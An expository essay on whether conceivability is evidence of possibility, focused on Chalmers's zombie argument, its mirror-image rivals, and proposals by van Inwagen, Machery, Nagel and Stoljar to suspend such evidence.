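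Some evidence suggests that this does not happen in arithmetic. Walsh reports that many of the extensions of set theory that mathematicians have found natural contradict one another, but that the stronger ones prove every arithmetical statement that the weaker ones prove. Different ways of strengthening our theories therefore seem to lead to the same arithmetic. However, nobody has defined "natural" precisely, and the theories may agree partly because people have tried so few. A defender of the negative thesis may have to say, as Chalmers does, that some questions about infinite sets have no determinate answer.

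### A series of better reasoners

Chalmers also sketches a way to avoid assuming that better reasoners are possible. We start with what seems conceivable to us, which includes reasoners somewhat better than ourselves. Those reasoners could presumably conceive of still better ones, and so on. If the series eventually stabilized, we might be able to define what is possible as what is conceivable at that point. Chalmers says this is not out of the question, but admits that it is not entirely clear.

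The series of oracles is the best model we have for this idea, because each level gives us an exact description of the next. There is always a more powerful reasoner, but the reasoners' verdicts on a particular question can stop changing, as they do on every question in arithmetic. So if the series ends at all, it should end when further reasoners would no longer change the verdict we are interested in.

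But a series can also settle down for a bad reason. Suppose a man is so conceited that he cannot conceive of anyone who reasons better than he does. His series ends with him, and by this test whatever he finds conceivable is possible. A less conceited thinker may conceive of better reasoners who all share a blind spot, and the series could then end with a mistake that none of them can notice. We would need a reason to think that the series had ended because there was nothing left to correct.

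An early error would also affect every later step. Unlike an oracle, "a better reasoner" has no exact definition, so someone who confused good reasoning with confidence would imagine increasingly confident people. Even if each thinker in the series had a 90% chance of conceiving of a reasoner who really was better, and the errors were independent, the chance that ten successive steps were all correct would be only about 35%.

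Turing's sequences suggest a further difficulty. After infinitely many steps, the series can continue only if somebody describes all the earlier reasoners together, and there may be many ways to do that. Some descriptions would lead to truths that others never reach, and an incorrect one could lead to falsehoods. No reasoner in the series so far could be sure of choosing the right one. If a definition of possibility depended on this choice, it would need a way of choosing that didn't already rely on knowing what is possible.

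The series may still describe well how people improve their judgements. Arnauld's beginner can conceive of someone who knows more geometry, ask that person about the triangle, and then learn enough to see why the answer is right. This works because he can come to understand the correction. But Chalmers's series has to continue through reasoners we could never follow, whose corrections we would have to accept without understanding them.

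### Do humans ever get beyond appearances?

Even if ideal conceivability entails possibility, as Chalmers's positive thesis holds, critics can still object that the thesis is useless to us, because humans only ever have prima facie conceivability. However long we think about an idea, we can report only that it still seems coherent.

The objection is too strong, because reflection sometimes leaves nothing to find. Consider whether a game of noughts and crosses can end in a draw. We can imagine one that ends like this:

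| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | O | X |
| X | O | O |
| O | X | X |

There are five crosses and four noughts, as there should be if crosses went first. None of the eight lines has three matching symbols. Since no line is complete in the final position, none can have been complete earlier, so the players could have put their symbols down in any order. We have not left out any detail that could matter, so a better reasoner would have nothing to correct. This is a case of ideal conceivability that a child can recognise.

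Even here, we might only seem to have checked all eight lines, but the same is true of every proof and every sum. If this possibility prevented us from knowing that a draw was conceivable, it would also prevent us from knowing that 7 times 13 is 91. It is a reason to check again or ask someone else to check, and after several people have done so, the chance of a mistake is tiny.

Longer pieces of reasoning can seem complete when they are not. In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. The theorem turned out to be true, but Kempe had not proved it. Computers can now check proofs line by line, which makes mistakes like this much less likely.

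Most philosophical thought experiments are more like a novel than like the game, because they leave out almost everything. When we imagine Germany winning the Second World War, for example, we don't specify the position of every soldier. Chalmers replies that such a scenario can still be secunda facie conceivable, meaning that it survives a fairly searching examination, and that this kind of conceivability is an extremely good guide to possibility.

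That is reasonable for the war, because we know a lot about how battles and soldiers work, and the missing details seem unlikely to matter. We have less reason to be confident when we don't know what the missing details would be like. For example, if we had been unable to understand how the grim reapers fitted together, we might never have noticed the contradiction.

The same goes for a reasoner whose superiority depends on concepts we could never acquire. We may find no contradiction in a description of what it would achieve, but we cannot examine its reasoning as we examined the game, so for us it is at best prima facie conceivable.

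We do not always need to conceive of better reasoners to know what they would conclude. Once we have checked every line in the drawn game, we can be sure that no mind will find a completed one, even if we know nothing about how that mind works.

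## The zombie argument and its mirror images

Philosophers have argued most about the step from conceivability to possibility in an argument about consciousness. A zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person but has no experiences. It pulls its hand away from a hot stove and complains about the pain, but feels nothing. If zombies are possible, our physical make-up does not guarantee that we are conscious. Goff and Papineau wrote in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?* that Chalmers's challenge, first published in the mid-1990s, had dominated the philosophy of mind for seventeen years.

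### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argues against physicalism, the view that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical. Physicalists have to accept that any possible world physically just like ours, with nothing added, contains the same experiences as ours. Kripke illustrated this with God creating the world. If physicalism is true, then once God had settled all the physical facts, he had nothing more to do to make people conscious.

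Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, argues roughly as follows:

1. It is conceivable that everything physical is just as it is in our world and nobody is conscious.
2. If this is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or a view called Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
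5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

"Conceivable" here means ideally conceivable, so step 1 implies that no better reasoner would find a contradiction in the story. Step 2 applies Chalmers's general thesis about conceivability and possibility.

The argument only requires you to conceive of a single physical duplicate of yourself who briefly sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background, rather than a whole world of zombies. Chalmers uses this to set aside objections that depend on how strange zombies are.

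### The exit for Russellian monism

Step 3 deals with the problem about water and XYZ. Like "water is XYZ", the zombie story might be primarily but not secondarily possible. That is, it might correctly describe a possible world without describing a way *our* physical world could have been.

Chalmers thinks the word "conscious" does not cause this problem, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can seem like water without being water. Words like "mass" are different, because physics describes what mass does, such as making things harder to accelerate, but not what mass is in itself. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of. In another world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do exactly what mass does here.

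Russellian monists think that consciousness comes from the inner nature of properties like mass and charge. These properties may be very simple experiences, or they may add up to experiences when arranged as they are in a brain. If this is right, zombies could exist in a world with schmass, which behaves like mass but has a different inner nature, but not in an exact duplicate of our world. When we imagine zombies, we keep fixed what physical things do, but we don't know their inner nature, so we can't tell which of these worlds we are imagining.

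Chalmers allows that Russellian monism may count as a kind of physicalism. But he points out that it has much in common with dualism (the view that consciousness is not physical) and that many physicalists will want to reject it.

### Are zombies conceivable?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies step 1. He thinks people who say they can conceive of zombies have not thought through what they are imagining. A zombie's brain does everything ours does, so the zombie notices its burns, remembers them, worries about getting more and can describe all this in detail. Dennett compares taking away its consciousness to taking away someone's health while leaving every organ working perfectly, which people could claim to imagine only if they misunderstood what health is.

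The comparison is fair only if consciousness, like health, is a matter of how things work. Some philosophers think this is true by definition, and that "pain" just means a state that injuries cause and that makes us avoid injury. If they are right, a zombie with a burnt hand is in pain, and the story contradicts itself. Balog finds this implausible in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, even though she is a physicalist. When she thinks she is in pain, she is not thinking about her behaviour or what some inner state does. The article *zapping the zombies* reports a common complaint that arguments like Dennett's rely too heavily on behaviour.

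Balog seems right about what "pain" means. Two biologists can agree that crabs avoid electric shocks, and agree on everything that happens in a crab's nerves when it avoids one, but still disagree about whether crabs feel pain. If "pain" were defined by what pain does, one of the biologists would be misusing the word.

A more cautious critic claims only that nobody is justified in saying the zombie story is free of contradictions. Yudkowsky writes in *Zombie Responses* (Read the Sequences) that not having seen a contradiction yet is very different from there not being one. Even simple conditions can be very hard to check for consistency. If a story involves 100 yes-or-no facts, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to combine them, and nobody knows a method for always quickly determining whether any combination satisfies all the conditions. A full physical description of a person would involve vastly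 more facts.

Chalmers replies that we don't have to search a physical description for a contradiction with the claim that nobody is conscious. However long the description is, it covers only how things are arranged and how they change. It could contradict that claim only if our concepts of arrangement and change were linked to our concept of experience. The only link he finds remotely tenable is defining experiences by what they do, and he rejects that definition. Similarly, we can know that no chess position implies that the players are bored without checking every position.

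This is a good answer to the worry about length, and it makes it likely that nobody could find a contradiction using only our current concepts. It is less convincing about reasoners who have concepts we lack. McGinn, for example, thinks that the link between brains and experiences depends on concepts that humans cannot form. If he is right, we should expect to fail to think of a link even if there is one.

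Some philosophers have tried to find a specific contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Daniel Giberman argued from principles about parts and wholes that zombies are not ideally conceivable. Morvarid (2020) replied that Giberman confuses the primary and secondary readings of "actually" in one of his main premises.

### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They often compare zombies to water that isn't H₂O. Chalmers argues in *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem* that the comparison doesn't help them, because a world with XYZ in its lakes is possible and fits what we imagine when we imagine water that isn't H₂O. To reject step 2, physicalists have to say that no possible world fits the zombie story. That would be a strong necessity, and Chalmers thinks there are no clear examples of one.

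In *Conceivability Arguments or the Revenge of the Zombies*, Balog tries to show that the argument undermines itself. She discusses a version that Chalmers shares with the philosopher Frank Jackson. If the argument works, there is a possible world that is physically like ours and contains nothing else. In that world, a zombie Jackson gives the same lectures as the real one and concludes that physicalism is false. But physicalism is true in his world, so one of his premises must be false. Balog argues that if Jackson's premises are true, the zombie's are too, so one of Jackson's premises must also be false.

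Whether the zombie's argument casts doubt on Jackson's depends on what the zombie means by "pain". Balog assumes that the word refers to some physical state of the zombie. The zombie's statement that people feel pain is then true, but like Jackson, he cannot deduce it from physics, because the word plays the same part in his thinking as in Jackson's. Chalmers replies that a zombie who says that somebody is conscious is wrong. If so, the zombie's argument has a false premise where Jackson's has a true one, and it does not cast doubt on Jackson's.

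Balog's interpretation has some merit. When a zombie tells his doctor that he has a pain in his left knee, she can use this to find the torn ligament, so it would be odd to say that he is talking about nothing. But a dualist can answer that "pain" means the feeling, and the zombie has no feelings. Since the dualist can reasonably reject Balog's assumption, Balog has not refuted the argument. But she has described how a purely physical creature might be unable to deduce truths about its own states from physics, which makes our inability to do so weaker evidence against physicalism.

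Allen and Cumpa raise another objection to step 2 in *The Necessity of Conceivability*. They argue that conceivability can prove possibility only if whatever is conceivable is conceivable in every possible world. But conceiving is a psychological process, which presumably depends on causes, and Chalmers thinks that causal laws could have been different. He must therefore either make an exception for conceiving or explain how it works without causes.

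Chalmers replies that a calculator also depends on causal laws, and under different laws it might display 90 for 7 times 13. The calculator would then be wrong, because the answer would still be 91. Likewise, different laws could change whether anyone reasons well about zombies, but not whether good reasoning would reveal a contradiction.

### Running the argument backwards

Other critics use Chalmers's method to argue for physicalism. In *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments* (2017), Campbell, Copeland and Deng argue that every conceivability argument of a certain common form has an equally valid "mirror argument" whose conclusion contradicts the original's.

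One example of a conceivability argument with a mirror image is about God. Some philosophers argue that a God who exists necessarily is conceivable, and therefore possible. If such a God is possible, then he exists in every possible world, including ours. The mirror argument says it is conceivable, and therefore possible, that there is no such God. But a God who exists necessarily would exist in every possible world, so if even one possible world lacks such a God, there is no such God.

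To construct a mirror image of the zombie argument, we need the idea of a bare duplicate of our world. This is a world with all the physical facts of ours and nothing else, except whatever those facts bring with them. All bare duplicates are exactly alike, because there is nothing extra in any of them that could make a difference. The two arguments then go like this:

| Step | Zombie argument | Mirror argument |
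|---|---|---|
| 1. This is conceivable | A bare duplicate where nobody is conscious | A bare duplicate where people are conscious as we are |
| 2. What is conceivable is possible | There could be such a world | There could be such a world |
| 3. All bare duplicates are alike | None of them contains consciousness | All of them contain consciousness |
| 4. Conclusion | Physicalism is false | Physicalism is true |

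At least one of the arguments must be wrong. According to Campbell and colleagues, a defender of the zombie argument has no good way to reject the mirror argument. If she denies its step 2, she admits that something can be conceivable but impossible, and zombies may be another example. If she denies step 1, she has to say that the idea of a conscious bare duplicate is contradictory. But showing that would already refute physicalism, so she would not need zombies. They compare her to a burglar who breaks down the door to unlatch a window from inside, then goes back out and climbs in through the window.

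She might say she isn't sure whether a conscious bare duplicate is conceivable. They reply that this only makes her unsure which problem she has. If she is 30% confident that the idea of such a duplicate contains a contradiction, she should be 30% confident that her argument is unnecessary and 70% confident that the mirror argument defeats it.

This reply is mistaken, because an undiscovered contradiction does not make other evidence unnecessary. Suppose she accepts step 2. Then exactly one of the two worlds is conceivable. They cannot both be conceivable, because they cannot both be possible, and reasoning could rule out both only if the physical description itself contained a contradiction. Suppose also that, thinking about each world separately, she would be 90% confident that the zombie world is conceivable and 50% confident that the conscious one is. If we treat these judgements as independent,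 the chance that only the zombie world is conceivable is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance that only the conscious world is conceivable is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Since exactly one world is conceivable, she should be 90% confident that it is the zombie world (0.45 / 0.50). If she had thought only about the conscious world, she would have been 50% confident, so thinking about the zombie world made a difference.

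If she were 90% confident about each world, both chances would be 0.09, and the zombie argument would give her no reason to prefer either side. She would also have reason to doubt step 2, because it implies that only one of the worlds is conceivable, when both seem to be. So how much the mirror argument matters depends on whether the two worlds really are equally conceivable.

### Anti-zombies

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, had already made a mirror argument of this kind about consciousness. He calls the conscious inhabitants of a bare physical duplicate of our world "anti-zombies". If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies. He concludes that the two arguments end in a stand-off, so the zombie argument gives us no independent reason to reject physicalism.

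Frankish designed his argument to avoid a reply that Chalmers had made to earlier ones. Those arguments began by claiming that it is conceivable that physical facts *necessitate* consciousness. This is a claim about every possible world, and Chalmers can say that we are not good at judging whether such claims are conceivable. Frankish asks us to imagine only one world, in which experiences are physical states.

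The anti-zombie argument also rules out Russellian monism. If people are conscious in a world that shares only our world's physical structure, then structure is enough for consciousness, whatever the inner nature of mass and charge. Brown's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism* develops a similar argument using the same technical framework as Chalmers.

VandenHombergh (2018), in *Consciousness, Conceivability, and Intrinsic Reduction*, argues that mirror arguments work better for some kinds of physicalism than for others. Some physicalists say that pain is identical to a physical state, such as the firing of C-fibres. Their mirror argument is simple. If it is conceivable that pain is C-fibre firing, then it is possible, and if two things could have been identical, they are identical. Other physicalists say only that the physical facts guarantee the facts about experience. Their mirror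 argument needs an extra assumption, such as that the duplicate contains nothing non-physical. Without it, we would just be imagining a conscious being with a body like ours, which dualists think we are.

Baysan and Wildman, in *Physicalism or Anti-Physicalism*, reject both the zombie argument and the anti-zombie argument because they think consciousness could be physical in some cases and non-physical in others. Frankish considers the related idea that we might have two matching sets of experiences, one physical and one not. He dismisses it because there is no reason to believe anything so complicated.

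### Are the two sides equally conceivable?

Chalmers's main reply to mirror arguments is that zombies are clearly conceivable and anti-zombies are not. Many people find it very hard to imagine how consciousness could be a physical process. He doesn't think the inconceivability of anti-zombies is obvious enough to use as a premise against physicalism, but he thinks physicalists can't take their conceivability for granted either.

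Sepetyi (2019), in *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, tries to show where the contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie might lie. We start with a purely physical copy of a human being, which consists of atoms moving in complicated ways. This description includes no experiences so far. If we then add experiences, the copy has something that was not there before, so it is no longer purely physical. Zombies don't raise this problem, because we don't add anything to the physical copy.

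This is the best reply to the mirror argument, but the step from "physics does not imply that there are experiences" to "experiences would be something extra" is too quick. Suppose a man doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and we ask him to picture a sky in which Hesperus is the only planet. He sees no Phosphorus in the picture and thinks that adding it would make two planets, so he concludes that the sky cannot contain Phosphorus. But Phosphorus was there from the start, under another name. A physicalist will say that we make the same mistake when we think of experiences as something to be added to the atoms.

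Sepetyi could answer that we can explain the man's mistake. He knows the planet as a light in the evening and as a light in the morning, and with enough information about its orbit he could work out that they are the same. But we seem to know pain directly, by feeling it. Some philosophers think that if we know a thing directly under two concepts, we must be able to tell by reflection that it is one thing. If they are right, pain is not a brain state, because we cannot tell by reflection that it is.

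Frankish responds that this principle, if true, would help to refute physicalism without any appeal to zombies. He adds that it may well be false, because what a concept refers to may depend on causes that we cannot discover by reflection. For example, my concept of pain may refer to whatever normally causes me to apply it, and that may be a state of my brain.

He also argues that how hard something is to imagine is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were different people, but reasoning alone cannot rule out either. This is correct, but if people have long tried to imagine something in detail and always failed, that is some reason to suspect a contradiction. In the case of consciousness the reason is weak, because we might instead fail because we lack the right concepts.

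The zombie argument gives some support to dualism for people who find anti-zombies much harder to make sense of than zombies. But that support comes mostly from their difficulty with anti-zombies, so they might do better to argue from that difficulty directly.

### Cutter's inconceivability argument

Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, does just that. He rejects physicalism but has never found the zombie argument entirely convincing. What strikes him is that he can't make sense of a vivid experience of pink consisting of nothing but the movements of colourless atoms that feel nothing. His argument is roughly:

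1. It is inconceivable that anyone has an experience wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If this is inconceivable, it is false.
3. If it is false, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

One fact holds "in virtue of" others when it consists in them. We can conceive of a party that consists in just teenagers dancing, drinking and playing music. We can't conceive of a ball being pink wholly in virtue of being round, although we can conceive of a ball that is both. Cutter thinks that we can likewise conceive of experiences and physical facts occurring together, but not of experiences occurring wholly in virtue of physical facts. He calls something "inconceivable" if not even an ideally rational mind could coherently imagine it. Like Chalmers, he leaves room for Russellian monism.

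Cutter prefers this argument because he thinks that some conceivable things are impossible. Suppose some particles are moving in such a way that they make up a wriggling worm. We can conceive of the same particles moving in the same way without making up anything. Many philosophers think that this is impossible, because particles arranged like that must make up something. The worm is still nothing over and above its particles, so being able to conceive of the particles without the worm does not show that the worm is something extra. But we can easily conceive of a worm wriggling in virtue of how its particles move, so the example does not threaten Cutter's argument.

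He concludes that someone can reasonably accept his argument and reject the zombie argument, but that anyone who accepts the zombie argument should accept his too. His argument avoids the problem about the worm. It also avoids the mirror argument in its original form, since it does not use the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible.

The difficulty is that step 2 treats inconceivability as a guide to what is false. People with a permanent mental age of nine would make serious mistakes if they rejected whatever they found inconceivable, so Cutter appeals to an ideal mind instead. He says that such a mind has all the concepts involved in the statement and no limits of memory or processing. If it has only those concepts, it might lack a further concept that connects atoms to experience. It could then find it inconceivable that atoms make up an experience, even if they do. If it has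 every concept that could help, step 2 is more plausible, but we have much less idea of what it could conceive, and so less reason to believe step 1.

Cutter can reply that we know some things about ideal minds, such as that none could conceive of 0 being equal to 1. He also thinks that no facts purely about structure and change could add up to an experience, however many of them physicists discover. This makes his case stronger than one based only on the limits of today's physics. But we can prove that 0 is not 1, whereas nobody has proved his claim about experience.

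### What philosophers think

David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about zombies in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of those who answered the question, about 37% accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible, about 24% that they are possible, and about 16% that they are inconceivable. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer. The shares were nearly the same in the 2009 survey.

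No view had the support of two fifths of those who answered, so most of them did not hold the correct view, whichever it is. This is good evidence that being a professional philosopher does not make someone reliable about whether zombies are possible. Of those who said zombies are conceivable, about three in five thought they are impossible, so many philosophers do not accept the step from conceivability to possibility in this case.

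Some of the disagreement may be about words. One philosopher might call zombies inconceivable because she thinks ideal reasoning would reveal a contradiction. Another might agree but still call them conceivable because they seem coherent at first. If we combine these two answers, about 53% of respondents thought zombies are impossible, more than twice as many as thought they are possible.

That majority is not strong evidence that zombies are impossible, because many philosophers probably decided about physicalism first. In the same survey, about 52% favoured physicalism about the mind and 32% rejected it. VandenHombergh lists several arguments for physicalism that do not depend on what we can conceive, such as its simplicity and scientists' past success in explaining things physically. Balog adds that dualists need many special laws to connect brain states with experiences, and have trouble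 explaining how experiences could affect what we do. Someone who finds these arguments convincing will conclude that zombies are impossible, however clearly she seems to conceive of them. Her answer then reflects her view of the arguments for physicalism, and is very little evidence of whether she can see a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

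## Suspending conceivability as evidence

After decades of argument, philosophers still disagree about whether zombies are possible. Some of them conclude that we should stop using conceivability as evidence on such questions, at least for now. They disagree about why, and so about how long. Some doubt that people will ever be good judges of possibilities far from ordinary life. Others think we lack a concept or a fact that would change what seems conceivable to us. Still others want to wait until scientists know more about the brain or philosophers have better standards for thought experiments.

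### Transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen made the best-known proposal of this kind in 1998. He thinks we know that many things are possible, for example that his table could have been two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he denies that we can work out whether there could be a perfect being, or whether he could have existed in a world with nothing material in it. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that he compares philosophers with people in prescientific times, who were good at judging distances to nearby things, so they trusted their eyes about the moon and stars too, and were badly wrong.

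Van Inwagen's main argument uses Yablo's account, on which we conceive of something by imagining a world that seems to make it true. He asks whether we can do this for iron that is as transparent as glass. Imagining a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for making some, and holds up a clear sheet to a cheering crowd, isn't enough, because a hoax would look the same. He thinks that to imagine transparent iron, we would have to imagine its structure in as much detail as physicists do when they try to explain superconductivity.

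The argument also applies to a machine with concepts beyond all human learning. If we picture the machine giving correct answers that astonish every expert, we have not imagined its concepts, because a machine that only reasoned faster than we do could give the same answers.

Van Inwagen thinks philosophers overlook this because they misuse logic. If a description contradicts itself, the thing it describes is impossible, and people slide into thinking that whatever logic does not rule out is possible. He compares this to using a map that marks some uninhabited islands, but not necessarily all of them. It would be foolish to move to an island just because the map did not mark it as uninhabited. The *Precis* adds Plantinga's example of a prime number that is also a prime minister, which involves no contradiction in formal logic.

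Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, object that van Inwagen's argument assumes too much about possible worlds. He holds that anything possible is part of a complete world, one in which every question is settled. They doubt that this is obvious. Something can happen at some time even if time has no instants, only stretches that can be divided endlessly. Similarly, iron could be transparent even if possibilities never add up to complete worlds. And if there are complete worlds, they see no reason why we must learn about one containing transparent iron before we can know that such iron is possible. We might know that first and infer that some world contains it.

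Van Inwagen's own example supports them, because nobody describes a whole world before deciding that a table could have been somewhere else. According to Vallicella's *Notes on Van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*, van Inwagen finds it mysterious how we know such things. That makes it hard for him to say where our ability to know them ends.

He can answer that we sometimes notice that a method has failed without knowing how it works. In philosophy, one sign of failure is that opposite claims of possibility seem equally good. Suppose one person says that he could have existed without anything material existing, adds that nothing immaterial could have been material, and concludes that he is immaterial. Another person makes the same argument with "material" and "immaterial" swapped, and concludes that he is material. At least one of them has misjudged what is possible, and neither can show that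 the mistake is the other's.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri also consider an argument from evolution. Our ancestors needed to judge what would happen if they crossed a river in flood, but not whether minds could exist without bodies, so there was no selection pressure to be good at the second kind of judgement. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reply that we could say the same about arithmetic with large prime numbers, which we rightly trust. But there is a special reason for caution about whether a mind could exist without a body, because we can't check our answer as we can check arithmetic, by another method or with a computer. In the end, they defend a weaker thesis than van Inwagen's, which they think is enough to support his advice about how to do philosophy.

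### Students in New Jersey and Hong Kong

Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. Philosophers often describe an unusual situation and ask what would be true in it. In one of Kripke's stories, all a man has heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem about arithmetic, but somebody called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. Kripke thought it obvious that when the man uses the name "Gödel", he is talking about the thief, not Schmidt.

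In 2004, Machery and three colleagues gave two stories of this kind to 31 students in New Jersey and 41 in Hong Kong. The New Jersey students gave Kripke's answer about 57% of the time, and the Hong Kong students about 32%. Other researchers have found that small changes in the wording or order of such stories can also affect people's answers.

Machery argues that a judgement affected by irrelevant factors like these is unreliable, so we should not depend on it. He also argues that if people who give different answers really disagree, neither side is in a better position to judge, so both should suspend judgement. If they only mean different things by their words, he says, we should find out what others mean before building theories on our own usage. He concludes that we will never know whether physicalism is true, and that philosophers should set such questions aside to study and improve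 concepts.

A reader asked Machery why we should still trust everyday thoughts, such as "If I had packed a lunch, I wouldn't be snacking so much." He replied that he could only speculate, but that our judgement seems to break down when a story separates things that normally go together. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She has a good reason for her belief about the time, but it is true only by luck. We rarely have to decide whether such a person knows the time, because people with good reasons are not usually right by luck. The zombie thought experiment also separates things that normally go together.

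This diagnosis cannot be the whole explanation. Machery and other colleagues later gave stories like the one about the clock to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In all four countries people tended to deny that the character had knowledge, though the stories are as strange as Kripke's.

The experiment with Kripke's story also has limited relevance to possibility. The students in both places could agree that Gödel might have stolen the theorem, but they disagreed about how to describe the situation if he had. On Yablo's account, their disagreement bears on whether an imagined situation makes a statement true, but not on whether the situation could arise.

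Strohminger, reviewing *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, argues that Machery's ban may apply to his own premises. He defines the method of cases broadly enough to include judgements about actual situations, and he has to make such a judgement when he decides whether the differences in the surveys are large enough to make people unreliable. He could restrict the ban to imaginary examples, but she notes that many influential works of philosophy hardly depend on those. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2023), in *Challenges for an experimentalist's skepticism about cases*, go further and call his criticism self-defeating, because it rests on claims of the same ambitious kind he wants philosophers to give up.

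The charge is not decisive, because a method can provide evidence of its own unreliability. If a thermometer gives two different readings for the same cup of tea, those readings are a reason not to trust it. But Machery still needs to show that the unreliability extends to questions that no survey has covered.

Strohminger also says that we can know necessary truths without imagining strange cases. If we know that something is true, and that it is necessary if true, we can infer that it is necessary. Her example is the law of non-contradiction. This inference works well for logic but is less helpful for water, because Kripke and Putnam persuaded people that water's chemistry is necessary partly by describing imaginary liquids.

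### Alligators under the bed

Psychologists have also tested judgements of possibility directly. Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or Impossible?*, asked 48 children between the ages of four and eight, and 16 adults, whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. Everyone tended to say that events adults considered impossible, such as walking through a wall, could not happen. But the children often said the same of events that adults considered merely improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. The youngest children still made this mistake when Shtulman and Carey asked the question in different ways in three further experiments.

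Shtulman and Carey think that when young children are asked whether an improbable event could happen, such as finding an alligator under the bed, they try to imagine circumstances in which it would, fail, and take their failure as evidence that there are none. An adult can think of a careless neighbour who keeps reptiles. If Shtulman and Carey are right, children get better at judging possibility partly by learning more about what causes events.

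This mainly gives philosophers reason to doubt arguments from inconceivability, such as Cutter's claim that nobody could have an experience wholly in virtue of physical facts. We may fail to imagine how something could be so because we know too little, like a child who has never heard of anyone keeping reptiles. The experiments give less reason to doubt arguments from conceivability, because the children called too few things possible, while critics of the zombie argument think its defenders call too many possible.

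Adults also distinguish between kinds of impossibility. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman compared impossible events, which break the laws of nature, with inconceivable events, which make no sense at all. Levitating a feather with one's mind is impossible, while levitating a feather with the number five is inconceivable. In the first experiment, people sorted descriptions of events into categories and readily separated the two kinds. In the second, people rated how likely the events were. Ratings for both kinds were close to zero and did not differ, so people were not telling them apart by how likely they seemed.

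In the third experiment, the researchers measured the probabilities that language models assigned to the same descriptions as strings of words. These probabilities also separated the impossible from the inconceivable, and predicted people's ratings of likelihood across the categories. Our sense of what is conceivable may therefore partly reflect which words we are used to seeing together. This would weaken the inference from conceivability to possibility, because a phrase can become familiar from philosophy books even if nothing could fit it. But the patterns in what people write also reflect what they know about the world, and the experiment does not show that people rely on these patterns when they judge.

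Judging whether a statement makes sense is much easier than judging whether it could have been true, which is what philosophers try to do. For example, the statement that there is a largest prime number makes sense, but it could not have been true. No experiment tests whether people judge correctly about zombies, because nobody can check their answers.

### The taste of a cigar

Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, calls conceivability and inconceivability our main evidence for what is possible and necessary, and he does not propose to give up this evidence in general. But he thinks zombies are impossible and seem conceivable only because our concepts are inadequate.

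Some concepts rule things out. We know that 379 has no parents just by knowing that it is a number. Others leave room for discoveries, as the ordinary concept of blood leaves room for finding out what blood is made of. Nagel thinks that our concept of experience does neither. He compares it to the concept of sound before anyone knew about sound waves. Nobody then would have known how to imagine a sound having microscopic parts, and people could easily have concluded that the concept of sound ruled it out.

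Nagel also explains how imagination could mislead us. He considers the taste of a cigar, and the brain state of someone who tastes it:

1. Suppose that the taste and the brain state cannot occur apart.
2. To imagine the taste from the inside, a smoker has to put himself in a conscious state that resembles tasting it.
3. His brain then has to be in a corresponding state, though he is not aware of this.
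4. So he will seem to be imagining the taste without the brain state, just as he would if they could occur apart.

What he seems to imagine would be the same whether or not they can occur apart, so he cannot use it to find out whether they can.

This is a good objection to Descartes's claim that he could have had his experiences without a body. It works less well against zombies, because imagining a brain with no experience does not require us to imagine any experience from the inside. Against zombies, Nagel argues that we think about bodies and experiences so differently that we would probably miss a necessary connection between them even if there were one. If so, our failure to find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie is weak evidence that there is none. It does not follow that there is a connection. Nagel believes in one because experiences and brain states seem to be systematically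 related as causes and effects.

Nagel thinks the suspension could end if someone devised a new concept, as physicists did when they introduced the electromagnetic field. The concept would describe a single kind of event, and from that description we could work out both what the event feels like and what happens in the brain. Someone who had the concept could look at a person's brain and understand why that person was tasting chocolate. Nagel says we cannot yet imagine such a solution. McGinn agrees with him about what is missing, but believes humans can never acquire the concept.

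### Slugs on a mosaic

Stoljar, in *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, thinks we lack facts. In his book *Ignorance and Imagination*, he illustrates this with a story about slugs that live on a mosaic. Every tile is either a triangle or shaped like a slice of pie, but the slugs can detect only triangles and whole circles. They can see how triangles make up a square. They can also imagine all the triangles staying where they are without any circles, so they conclude that circles are something extra. As a review of the book points out, they would not be puzzled if they knew about the slices.

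In the same way, Stoljar says, we probably don't know about some type of physical fact that matters to consciousness. In the zombie argument, we imagine keeping all the physical facts the same and removing consciousness. If "all" includes the facts we don't know about, we have not really conceived of this. If it includes only the facts we do know about, the argument shows at most that consciousness depends on something beyond those facts, which may still be physical.

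Critics reply that we already know the relevant facts. The philosopher David Lewis said that we understand the physics of ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and brains are made of ordinary matter. Stoljar answers that we understand, for example, how a brain's mass depends on the mass of its parts, but not how consciousness depends on the brain. This answer is not enough on its own, because a dualist agrees that we do not know how consciousness depends on the brain, but thinks we are missing a law connecting physical facts with experiences, not another physical fact.

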